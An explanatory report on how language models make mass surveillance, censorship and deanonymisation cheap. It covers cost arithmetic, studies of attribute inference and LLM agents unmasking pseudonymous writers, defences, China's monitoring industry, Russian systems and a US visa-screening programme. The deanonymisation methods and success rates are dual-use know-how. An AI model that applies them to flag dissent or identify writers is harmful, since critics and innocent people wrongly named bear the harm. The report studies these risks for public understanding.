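# Language models as tools of illegitimate surveillance and censorship

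## What is the risk, and how does a language model make mass monitoring cheap?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can summarise a document, answer questions about it or categorise it for a fraction of a cent a page. A firm can use this ability to sort complaints, and a government can use it to find its critics, then delete what they write or pursue them for it. Researchers on AI risk call the government's use illegitimate surveillance and censorship.

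The label comes from a taxonomy of twenty-one risks that researchers at the AI company DeepMind published in December 2021. They classed it as a malicious use and gave the example of an imagined model complying with a request to "flag any content that criticises the government". They rated the risk "anticipated", meaning that its likelihood needed further analysis, rather than "observed", their term for problems already documented. A leaked Chinese dataset has since provided evidence of attempts to use language models this way.

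They argue that sifting a whole population's communications used to take millions of human analysts, but a language model that has seen a few examples can now pick out a given type of text with high accuracy, as content moderation on social networks already suggested. This makes it cheaper to find dissenters and to suppress their posts one by one. People who expect someone to read their messages then start to censor themselves, which is called the chilling effect. The fall in cost follows from simple arithmetic, but the accuracy is less certain, and the best-known evidence on self-censorship predates language models.

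### What makes monitoring illegitimate

Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of what people say or do. This report mainly covers surveillance of text. Censorship is the suppression of speech by a state, or by a company acting under state orders or pressure. Neither is wrong by definition. For example, few people object when police with a warrant read a suspect's messages.

International law provides a test for whether censorship or surveillance is legitimate. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression. Its third paragraph allows only restrictions that are provided by law and necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, also requires proportionality, so a state must choose the least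 intrusive measure that would achieve its aim. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and UN human rights bodies apply a similar test to surveillance, which must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

The request in the DeepMind taxonomy fails at the second step because shielding a government from criticism is not a permitted aim. The Committee stated in General Comment 34 (2011) that even heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism. Proportionality matters more when the aim is legitimate, such as finding people who plan violence. Finding those few by reading what everyone writes means monitoring many people whom nobody suspects. The cost of doing this used to limit it somewhat, whatever the law allowed.

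### From keyword filter to prompted model

Suppose someone posts, "Thank you, Minister, for the new diet. My whole street has lost weight." The post complains about food shortages but contains no word that a censor would think of banning.

A keyword filter compares each post with a list of forbidden strings. It misses this post unless the list contains "Minister" or "diet", but those words would also block praise for the minister and diet recipes. PromptRiskDB's *Surveillance and Censorship*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, describes existing censorship measures as often crude and possible to evade.

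A trained classifier does better. People label thousands of posts as acceptable or not, and an algorithm learns which combinations of words go with each label. But if those posts date from before the shortage, the classifier won't have learned to flag "diet", and it will treat "Thank you, Minister" as praise. People have to label more posts for each new topic, which takes time and staff.

To turn a language model into a few-shot classifier, the censor writes an instruction in ordinary language ("flag posts that mock the government's handling of food supplies, including ironic ones") and adds perhaps five examples. The instruction and examples go before the post in the prompt and change which answer the model calculates to be most probable, so no retraining is needed. The model's training text includes a great deal of irony and many accounts of hunger making people thin, so it can readily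 catch satire and allusion, and covering a new topic takes only one more sentence of instruction. But a joke that began yesterday, or one that only a village understands, won't be in the training data, and the model will miss it until somebody explains it in the prompt.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

How useful such a classifier is depends heavily on how rare the wanted posts are. The following case is illustrative, and its error rates are assumptions. A platform carries 10 million posts a day, of which 1 in 1,000, or 10,000, express dissent. The model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That produces 9,500 true flags and 99,900 false positives, harmless posts that the classifier flags. Precision, the share of flagged posts that really belong to the category sought, is about 9%. With p for the share of dissent among all posts, r for the share of it that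 the model catches and f for the share of other posts that it wrongly flags:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually dissent, is low mainly because dissent is rare. The same model would reach 49% if dissent made up 1 post in 100, but less than 0.1% if it made up 1 in 100,000.

A second pass over the flagged posts usually improves precision less than its error rates suggest, because it rarely errs independently of the first. If the errors were independent, a second pass with the same error rates would leave 9,025 true flags and 999 false ones, a precision of about 90%. But if one model misreads a sarcastic film review as politics, another model trained on much the same text probably will too, and running the same model twice helps even less. If the second pass cleared only 70% of the false flags, 29,970 would remain and precision would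 be 23%.

Human reviewers make different mistakes than a model does, and the model makes it affordable to employ them by reducing the number of posts they have to read. At 10 seconds a post, reading all 10 million would take about 3,470 eight-hour shifts a day, while reading only the 109,400 flagged in the first pass would take 38.

Running the model costs little. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At a generous 200 tokens a post, the day's posts come to 2 billion tokens. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model meant for high-volume work, so reading them costs $600. A five-token verdict on each post, at $2.50 per million tokens, adds $125. The instruction adds about $30 if it is 500 tokens long and the operator packs fifty posts into each request. The total is about $755 a day, whereas human readers would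 cost about $69,000 even at $20 a shift.

A stronger model costs more but is still cheap. At the $0.75 per million tokens that Google lists for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the input costs $1,500. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is cheaper still, at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens during off-peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). At those prices, the day's posts and verdicts would cost about 2,200 yuan. These figures exclude the cost of obtaining the posts, though a state that can order platforms to hand them over may not pay much for them.

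A precision of 9% is far too low for arrests without human review, but it may work very well for deletion. The 99,900 harmless posts lost each day are only 1% of the traffic, and the loss falls on ordinary users rather than the censor. Someone who writes 300 harmless posts in a month would have three of them wrongly flagged on average. *Large language models will be great for censorship*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a 20% success rate can dampen the spread of true information.

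### What a text gives away about its writer

Besides sorting posts, a state that wants to act against a critic has to identify the critic, and many people write under pseudonyms. Attribute inference narrows the list of possible authors by deducing facts the writer never stated, such as home city, age or politics, from what they did write.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *Beyond Memorization*. They spent about 112 hours hand-labelling 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments, for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4, the strongest, matched the human label on its first guess in 85.5% of cases and within three guesses in 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). It scored 86.2% on location, which it had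 to name without a list of options. In the paper's example, a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" was enough to place the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

The human labellers, unlike the model, could see which forum a comment came from and search the web. The model still cost only a hundredth as much and took a 240th of the time. However, the score measures agreement with careful human readers, because nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users, and Staab and colleagues drew the comments from forums where personal details were likely to appear. The eight attributes also did not include political opinion, so the result is more relevant to finding a known dissenter than to working out who is a dissenter.

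*GraphProfiler* (2026) turns a user's post history into a graph of facts, each linked to the post it came from. It inferred attributes correctly in 86.7% of cases on a synthetic benchmark, slightly below the best text-only methods, but it cited supporting posts for over 98% of its predictions, which would give an investigator a profile with references. Deleting the cited posts reduced its accuracy far more than deleting the same number at random, so the predictions did largely depend on them.

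*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a model that runs searches and uses the results to choose the next ones. Starting from a name and an employer, it built profiles of 30 computer scientists who had consented. With GPT-4o it found about 70 facts per person in a little over five minutes, and 92% of them were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes to find 15 facts, all correct. The agent cost less than $3 per person. Academics leave unusually full public records, so the team chose them as a worst case.

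### Putting a name to an account

Deanonymisation is the last step, linking a pseudonym to a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. They removed names, links and handles from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

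For larger populations, the team built a pipeline in which a model first extracts identifying details from each person's posts. The pipeline then shortlists candidates using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. A reasoning model picks the most likely candidate or abstains, and the system gives an answer only if confidence passes a threshold. The researchers compared 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and set the threshold so that 99% of the answers were right. The pipeline found 45.1% of the matches, while an older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

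The problem of rare targets applies here too, because most accounts that a state might examine will have no match in its files. Lermen and colleagues simulated this with Reddit histories that they had split in two. Even when only one account in 10,000 had a match, one version of the attack found about 9% of the matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The study's main weakness is its subjects, because people who link their forum account to their CV are not hiding. The researchers expect an attacker to succeed less often against people who are hiding, but they see no reason for the rate of wrong guesses to be higher.

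By November 2026, language models could identify some writers without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published those reviews, so the model cannot have memorised who wrote them. It also correctly gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more.

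People are more exposed the more they have written in public. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the forum over the previous year, and 2% of comments by people with none. A dissident who has published nothing is therefore fairly safe from this method, but a columnist who starts an anonymous account is not. The open-weight model in the test, which anyone can download and run, identified only 5% of the conference reviewers.

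Web search closes much of that gap. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on 822 synthetic interviews built on public facts about real people. The five best set-ups identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. When the right name appeared in an agent's search results but the agent settled on another answer, it named a specific innocent person 82% of the time.

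### How well the defences work

Removing identifying details before publishing is only a partial defence. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed every place name it could detect, but GPT-4's accuracy at guessing the writers' locations fell only from 86% to 55%. Dialect and local habits remained in the text. The anonymiser worked best when people had stated a fact outright and barely worked on the subtlest clues.

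Wen and Li compared six defences on 143 of their interviews, each already solved by at least one attacker. The figures are averages over twelve attacking set-ups.

| Defence | Subjects identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and other named entities | 62.0% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as risky | 48.4% |
| Masking named entities, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
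| Deleting the risky passages | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work, because a determined attacker can try several models. After masking, 85.3% of the subjects were still identified by at least one of the twelve models. The most effective defence in the table, instructing the model to withhold the name, is the least relevant to state surveillance, because the attacker writes the instructions. Even when models obeyed, the name was already in their search results in 37% of cases.

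Having a language model rewrite a text helps protect the writer if somebody tests the result. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that a single rewrite gave little protection. A method that rewrites the text, attacks its own output and adapts the scope of its edits cut successful identifications to between 0 and 7 out of 53. Ordinary users get less protection. In *Beyond PII* (2025), ChatGPT's rewrites blocked the unwanted inference for half of the texts, and a tool designed to remove explicit personal data blocked it for at most 24%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combines anonymisation with an added string of characters that pushes a model to refuse the task. Only the anonymisation is available for closed models, and a censor who noticed the string could presumably remove it.

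Models rarely refuse. Desai and colleagues found that the Claude models, which refused most often, did so on under 2% of documents. Precautions a writer takes from now on do not affect old posts, and deleting those posts does not remove what existing models have already learned from them.

### Chilling effects

The last step in the DeepMind argument is that people change what they say when they expect to be watched. The best-known evidence comes from the period after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after the news broke, although reading them was legal. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) found in an experiment that reminding participants of government monitoring made many of them less willing to voice an opinion they believed to be unpopular.

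Neither study involved language models, and both took place in a democracy where the readers and speakers ran little risk of prison. So far, the evidence on language models concerns how people feel. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a Chinese social media case in which AI search tools had compiled scattered information about students, and found a widespread sense of helplessness. They did not measure whether people who feel helpless then write less.

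If the effect carries over, it does not require accurate classifiers. People silence themselves because they believe someone may be reading, and a user whose harmless post disappears cannot tell whether the removal was a false positive or a warning.

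## How do China and Russia use AI to monitor and censor, and could it make their rule permanent?

The American non-profit Freedom House grades countries on internet freedom every year, and its 2023 report focused on the use of AI for repression. It counted more than 20 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the report covered 70 countries, ranked China, Myanmar and Iran as the worst for internet freedom, and warned that AI makes surveillance faster, cheaper and more effective.

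The newest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), ranks the same three countries lowest and reports a sixteenth consecutive year of decline. Conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8. A year earlier, *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies* (Freedom House, 2025) counted 27 declines, but Freedom House has since cut its coverage to 38 countries, so the two counts are not comparable.

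The 2026 edition contains little about AI, and the harshest measures in it are crude. Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days, and Moscow had a 19-day mobile internet shutdown in March 2026. Shutdowns stop business along with dissent, so governments have a reason to want more selective tools, which an industry in China sells.

### The leaked Chinese dataset

The best-known evidence that this industry uses language models comes from an unprotected database. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari security newsletter, found it on a server belonging to Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives the database's size as 300 GB. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (March 2025) reports that it held 133,000 items, the latest from December 2024.

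Each item pairs a text with the same instruction to a language model. The China Media Project, a research group, translated the instruction. It gives the model the role of a "data annotator for public sentiment management" whose work will go to "public opinion monitoring services", which the Chinese state and its contractors use to track online discussion for signs of discontent. The model has to put each text into one of 38 categories, ranging from sports and culture to politics, and return the answer in a format that other software can read. Military matters, social developments and current affairs are labeled "highest priority".

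In one item, a business owner complains that local police are extorting money from entrepreneurs. Another describes run-down country towns where only old people and children remain. A third, which a keyword filter would be very unlikely to catch, is an anecdote about how power fades, based on the proverb "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter".

Other items are harmless to the government or even help it. The military texts include a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers, which was part of a state media campaign. The China Media Project concluded that the model sorts texts by subject, regardless of whether they are accurate. A "highest priority" label therefore means that a text is worth someone's attention, not necessarily that it is hostile. TechCrunch also describes an order to flag political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders, which would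 require the model to judge what the writer meant. The China Media Project, which analysed only a small part of the data, doesn't mention this order.

TechCrunch calls the find a censorship machine and the texts training data. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined the dataset for TechCrunch, was more careful and called it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates *want* to use language models for repression. The China Media Project instead sees a labelling job for the monitoring industry. Baidu's public chatbot, Ernie Bot, returns a category when given the prompt and an article, so the job does not need a specially trained model. The China Media Project's reading fits the wording of the prompt better and explains why anyone would label sports news. But monitoring and censorship are closely connected. Michael Caster of the rights organisation Article 19 told TechCrunch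 that "public opinion work", the purpose given in the data, typically means censorship and propaganda.

TechCrunch has the stronger position on Baidu's role. It notes that all kinds of organisations rent server space from companies like Baidu, so storage on Baidu's servers is not evidence that Baidu was involved. The China Media Project writes that the dataset "strongly suggests" Baidu is automating its reviewers' work, but concedes that it could not confirm Baidu as the source.

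The dataset shows that by late 2024 somebody had set up a language model to sort Chinese texts for monitoring on a large scale. The published accounts don't identify who built the dataset, or show that anybody trained a model on it or deleted posts because of it.

### The market for monitoring and censorship

The China Media Project traces the monitoring industry to 2007, when parents searching for missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that held over 400 people in slave-like conditions. Online anger spread faster than officials could contain it. State media, private firms and universities then set up centres to spot the next scandal early. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes how the market grew after a 2016 directive made government units at all levels responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus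 now routinely pay firms to track what people write about them.

These firms are adding language models, often DeepSeek's R1, to their products. GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, claims that DeepSeek's models have made its monitoring more effective, but a vendor's claim about its own product is weak evidence. Ohlberg found less automation in the systems used to flood discussions with pro-government comments. Most of them still depend on human operators, and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing.

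The central government encourages the trend. In a guide translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, China's internet regulator urges government offices at every level to use AI models for purposes that include more effective surveillance. Some of what companies and local governments have announced has not yet been put into practice. China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026) covers proposals to add AI to the "grid" system, in which community workers each watch over a few streets and report incidents through an app. Huawei has filed a patent for locating the photographs these workers upload, and a research unit in Jiangxi province has outlined a system that would predict incidents from their reports.

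Censorship tools are further along. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traces the market for them to Chinese law, which makes platforms responsible for policing their users. Every small platform therefore needs a censorship system, and large companies can sell the ones they have already built. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a service that checks text, images, audio and video. Its in-house system gives users risk scores and can check group messages in workplace chats. Baidu uses its Ernie models to screen uploads and can install the software on a client's own servers, which suits state bodies that have to keep their data in China. Ryan and colleagues also list ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a seller, but their case study covers only how the company ranks and filters content on its own video app.

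Baidu's product also divides the work between a model and human reviewers. The model first sorts posts into high-risk and ordinary queues. Reviewers then handle satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context, and their decisions become training data for the model. Ryan and colleagues checked this division against about 100 job advertisements from 2025. Employers wanted reviewers with "political acumen" who could spot a sensitive story early, and many expected them to report the system's mistakes and new slang to the engineers. Most of the jobs were entry-level and paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. The advertisements show that companies still need human reviewers, but not whether they need fewer than before.

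The Chinese state is paying to develop language models that can monitor text in minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to interest commercial developers, and Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other large Chinese models handle their languages poorly. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its stated goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect topics, track trends and issue early warnings. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned operator, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei chips. Ryan and colleagues say these systems are in development and some are being tested. For now, some companies advertise for reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur.

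Outsiders can seldom tell which technology removed a given post. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong activist and former legislator, reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality" that never arrived. Law offers this as an example of AI-powered censorship, but the same phrase also vanished when another user tested it, and a simple list of banned words would have the same effect. Apart from the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI has linked to Chinese police, there is hardly any public evidence of a language model being used on a particular person's words.

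### Russia's systems look at pictures and traffic

Russia's best-known automated censorship system is Oculus, which belongs to the communications regulator Roskomnadzor. An official announced on 13 February 2023 that it was operational. According to DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023), it uses computer vision to recognise symbols, scenes and actions in images and videos, and it can read text in them. It searches for extremist themes, calls for illegal gatherings, drugs, suicide and "LGBT propaganda". Officials also said it could identify faces behind a beard or a mask.

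The regulator's figures exaggerate how much faster Oculus is than staff. The regulator claims that Oculus can analyse more than 200,000 images and videos a day, whereas staff used to manage about 200. But Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023) gives the staff rate as 106 *illegal* images and 101 *illegal* videos a day, which leaves out any legal material they checked. The Oculus figure includes everything the system scans, most of which is presumably legal.

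Oculus is probably not a language model. Officials opened the 57.7-million-ruble tender for it in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content* (2022) describes a plan to cover texts, photos and videos on websites, social media and messengers, but at the launch officials spoke only of images and videos. They planned an upgrade by 2025 that would recognise postures, complex handwriting and drawings, which are all computer vision tasks. An older project, Vepr, looks for "information tension hotspots", according to leaked data that DFRLab reported on, but it is unclear what kind of model it uses.

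Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor spent 2.27 billion rubles on a new machine-learning system that supplements the filters already installed on Russian networks. That is about forty times what Oculus cost. In its planning document, the regulator discloses only that the system runs on a Russian-made model and on the agency's own infrastructure. The system probably targets virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that people use to reach blocked sites. Specialists cited in *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей* (2026), from the regional news site Псковская Лента Новостей, expect such a system to detect VPNs from the size and timing of data packets and the length of sessions. These measurements don't reveal what a user wrote, and analysing them doesn't require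 a language model.

Russia's spending has not stopped people from using VPNs so far. Roskomnadzor aims to block 92% of VPN traffic by 2030, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that the regulator's technology could not deal with newer protocols such as VLESS, which disguise a VPN connection as ordinary web browsing. The machine-learning filter may do better, but Meduza notes that when a ministry proposed in October to use AI against VPNs, experts warned of wrongful blocking. Russia also hardly needed AI to punish people for what they wrote. The human rights project Network Freedoms documented 779 prosecutions for online activity in 2022, before Oculus was fully operational.

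### The argument that such rule could become permanent

"The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, is the standard statement of the fear that a dictatorship could become permanent. Caplan's subject is stable totalitarianism, meaning total control by a government that lasts for centuries. He argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and Maoist China ended because old leaders died and their successors relaxed the system, not because the people revolted. The successors had lost faith in the system and could see richer and freer countries abroad. New technology might remove these weaknesses, and Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand more.

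Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Authoritarian governments lose power when opponents manage to organise, when the ruling group splits, or when officials refuse orders.
2. Opponents have been able to organise partly because no state could afford to read everything people wrote.
3. Language models make that reading affordable.
4. They also do work that used to require thousands of officials, any of whom might refuse, leak or sympathise.
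5. A government that has closed off these routes can stay in power indefinitely.

The arithmetic in the previous section supports the claim that mass reading is now affordable, but the claim about officials is only partly right. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East German security forces did not use force against some 70,000 marchers, and the regime collapsed within weeks. A language model can replace the people who read letters but not those who would have had to shoot. When protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, according to Vesteinsson, which required many men to obey orders. Automation does reduce the number of censors who might rebel, and Baidu's review platform logs every decision the remaining censors make.

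The claim that AI could make their rule permanent is the weakest part of the argument. If Caplan is right about how totalitarian rule ended, cheap monitoring of ordinary citizens would have changed little, because the people who ended it were at the top of the regime. Language models would matter more if a leader used them to screen out reformers among colleagues and possible heirs. Bangladesh is a recent counterexample, though a weak one because its government had nothing like China's tools. Sheikh Hasina's government censored and surveilled people extensively and cut off the internet during the 2024 uprising, but it still fell.

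### The authoritarian data problem

One objection is that the more a state represses its people, the less accurate its AI classifiers should become. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts called this the authoritarian data problem in 2023. People who fear punishment express less dissent, or switch to puns and code words, so the examples that a classifier learns from become scarce and unrepresentative.

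A state could fill the gap with posts from platforms outside its control, such as X or Facebook. Law doubts that this works well, because Chinese users on domestic platforms express political views in their own style and code. Law also reports that academic studies simulated this and found that adding foreign data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data.

Few-shot classifiers weaken this objection considerably because they don't need thousands of labelled local posts. The underlying model has already learned from an enormous amount of uncensored text, including criticism of the Chinese government in Chinese. The simulations, as Law describes them, concerned the training data of censorship systems. They apply directly to a classifier that learns which speech is forbidden from its training posts, but much less to a model that gets those rules from its prompt. A better test would give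 a prompted model coded posts from periods of light and heavy censorship and compare how many it catches from each.

The data problem remains in three cases. First, Chinese rules may reintroduce it in domestic models. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2025 national standard that requires AI providers to exclude any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information". A model trained on less dissent may recognise less of it, although a censor could use a foreign open-weight model. Second, uncensored text in Uyghur and Tibetan is scarce abroad as well. Third, a model still misses new codes until someone explains them, so companies have good reason to keep hiring people who follow online trends. When demonstrators against the COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, there was no text to detect, and Law notes that the authorities reacted slowly.

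However much data a government collects, it can't learn what people think but never write down. If it has frightened its critics into silence, it can't tell them apart from its supporters, and it may be badly surprised when the critics all speak out at once.

### Savings and resistance

Whether AI has made repression cheaper overall is unproven. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security, in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That figure predates the use of language models, so it cannot show what they have saved. But it suggests that the savings on censors would be small. Even 50,000 reviewers at 6,000 yuan a month would cost 3.6 billion yuan a year, under 0.3% of the total, and platforms, not the government, pay many of them. Language models mainly help a government by reading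 text that nobody read before.

Law expects the system to be most vulnerable in a crisis, when dissent surges and reviewers can't keep up. In the previous section's example, checking the flagged posts took 38 eight-hour shifts a day when one post in 1,000 was dissent. If dissent rose to one post in ten, it would take about 360 shifts. A large platform could probably staff that many, so a slogan the model does not recognise is a bigger threat to the censor than the volume of posts.

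Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi of the Carnegie Endowment argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the technology also gives activists new ways to organise and expose corruption. This helps most where activists can still reach each other and an audience, and the shutdowns in Iran and Russia disrupt that contact. Law advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write as plainly as possible, because censors at home can learn from every pun they post there.

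## When do monitoring and moderation in democracies become illegitimate?

The human-rights test of legality, permitted aim, necessity and proportionality also applies to democracies. They monitor what people write too, but lawsuits can force their officials to explain under oath what they looked for and why. The best-documented case is the US State Department's review of foreigners' social media.

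### The "Catch and Revoke" programme

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who seemed to support Hamas, and then revoke their visas. The initiative, called "Catch and Revoke", was to include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) collects much of what has since become public. In it, three trade unions with many foreign members at universities sue the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

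The unions believe that officials search for descriptions of Israel as an apartheid state and calls for an arms embargo on it, citing testimony by John Armstrong, a senior consular official. They believe officials also search for criticism of the Trump administration and comments making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

Officials have confirmed parts of this. In a cable of 25 March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told consulates to refer certain applicants for student and exchange visas for a mandatory social media check. The State Department extended the checks to all such applicants in June and to skilled workers on H-1B visas in December. On 14 October it published examples of posts about Kirk that had led it to revoke six people's visas. Higher Ed Dive puts the number of revoked student visas in the hundreds. That fits the department's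 figures from August 2025. It said then that it had revoked some 6,000 student visas, 200 to 300 of them for support for terrorism and most of the rest for overstays and crimes.

The department seldom needs to work out who is behind an account, because a 2019 rule requires nearly all visa applicants to list the social media handles they used in the previous five years. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, records in *Doc Society v. Rubio* that it challenged the rule in a case that has since ended.

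### What the software did and what people did

The Intercept (2025) calls the programme "AI-powered", but there is no public evidence that a language model read the posts. UAW, CWA and AFT mention AI and automated tools but don't name a language model. Some of the products they cite, such as Babel Street's and Fivecast's, were in government use before language models became common. In a purchasing document, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency, justified buying another product, Penlink, by saying that its databases reveal patterns and links between people that manual searches would miss. This describes matching records, which doesn't require software that understands an argument about Gaza. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), ICE also sought contractors in 2025 to rate social media posts as positive, neutral or negative,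 which older classifiers can do too.

People did much of the documented work. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* (2025) summarises the unions' allegations about a DHS "Tiger Team" of analysts who compiled files on speakers. Peter Hatch, an ICE official, testified in July 2025 that the team had looked into about 5,000 names, many from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists pro-Palestinian activists. The team wrote reports on 100 to 200 of those people. USCIS, the agency that handles green cards, reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 50 per working day, which a modest office could do by hand.

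In August 2025, officials said they were reviewing all 55 million people who hold US visas. AI would matter far more for this review than for the rest of the programme, because nobody could check that many people by hand. The public also knows less about this review than about any other part.

### The government's case and the rulings

In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York cites two executive orders in the government's defence. One is meant to protect Americans from foreigners who plan attacks, threaten national security or "espouse hateful ideology", and the other responds to antisemitic harassment and violence, especially on campuses. The government also notes that Rubio's cable allows officers to revoke a visa only on "particularized information" that makes the holder ineligible under the law,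 so mere suspicion is not enough. Most of the brief, however, concerns whether the court may hear the case. The government argues that no union member faces a credible threat, and that Congress reserved challenges to deportation for the immigration courts.

Two judges have ruled against the government in related cases. In the first, professors' associations challenged the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and faculty. After a nine-day trial, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, held on 30 September 2025 that the policy was unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that Young also found the policy arbitrary because officials had used immigration law in an unprecedented way. He found that the policy was meant to chill pro-Palestinian speech and criticism of Israel, according to the Knight First Amendment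 Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

In January 2026 Young set the policy aside and gave the associations' members a quick way to contest any adverse change to their immigration status. The appeals court has suspended the second measure. The ACLU argues in *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that this measure is too weak, because every targeted person would have to go to court, possibly from detention. The ACLU also opposes an injunction that protects only members, because the associations would have to give the government their membership lists. The government filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026, and the appeal has no hearing date yet.

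The second ruling came on 28 August 2026, in a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper. Judge Noël Wise ruled for the paper on six of its eight claims, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration* (2026). Wise wrote in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) that free speech "is not the government's to take." The Associated Press's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026) reports that some international students had been afraid to speak out because of the deportation threat.

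Both rulings concern what officials did to people because of their speech, while the unions' case challenges the reading of posts itself. In May 2026, the unions cited a new Supreme Court decision to support their right to sue, as Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2025) notes. They also added allegations to the complaint, including that USCIS training materials give the slogan "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" as an example of a post that should weigh heavily against a green card.

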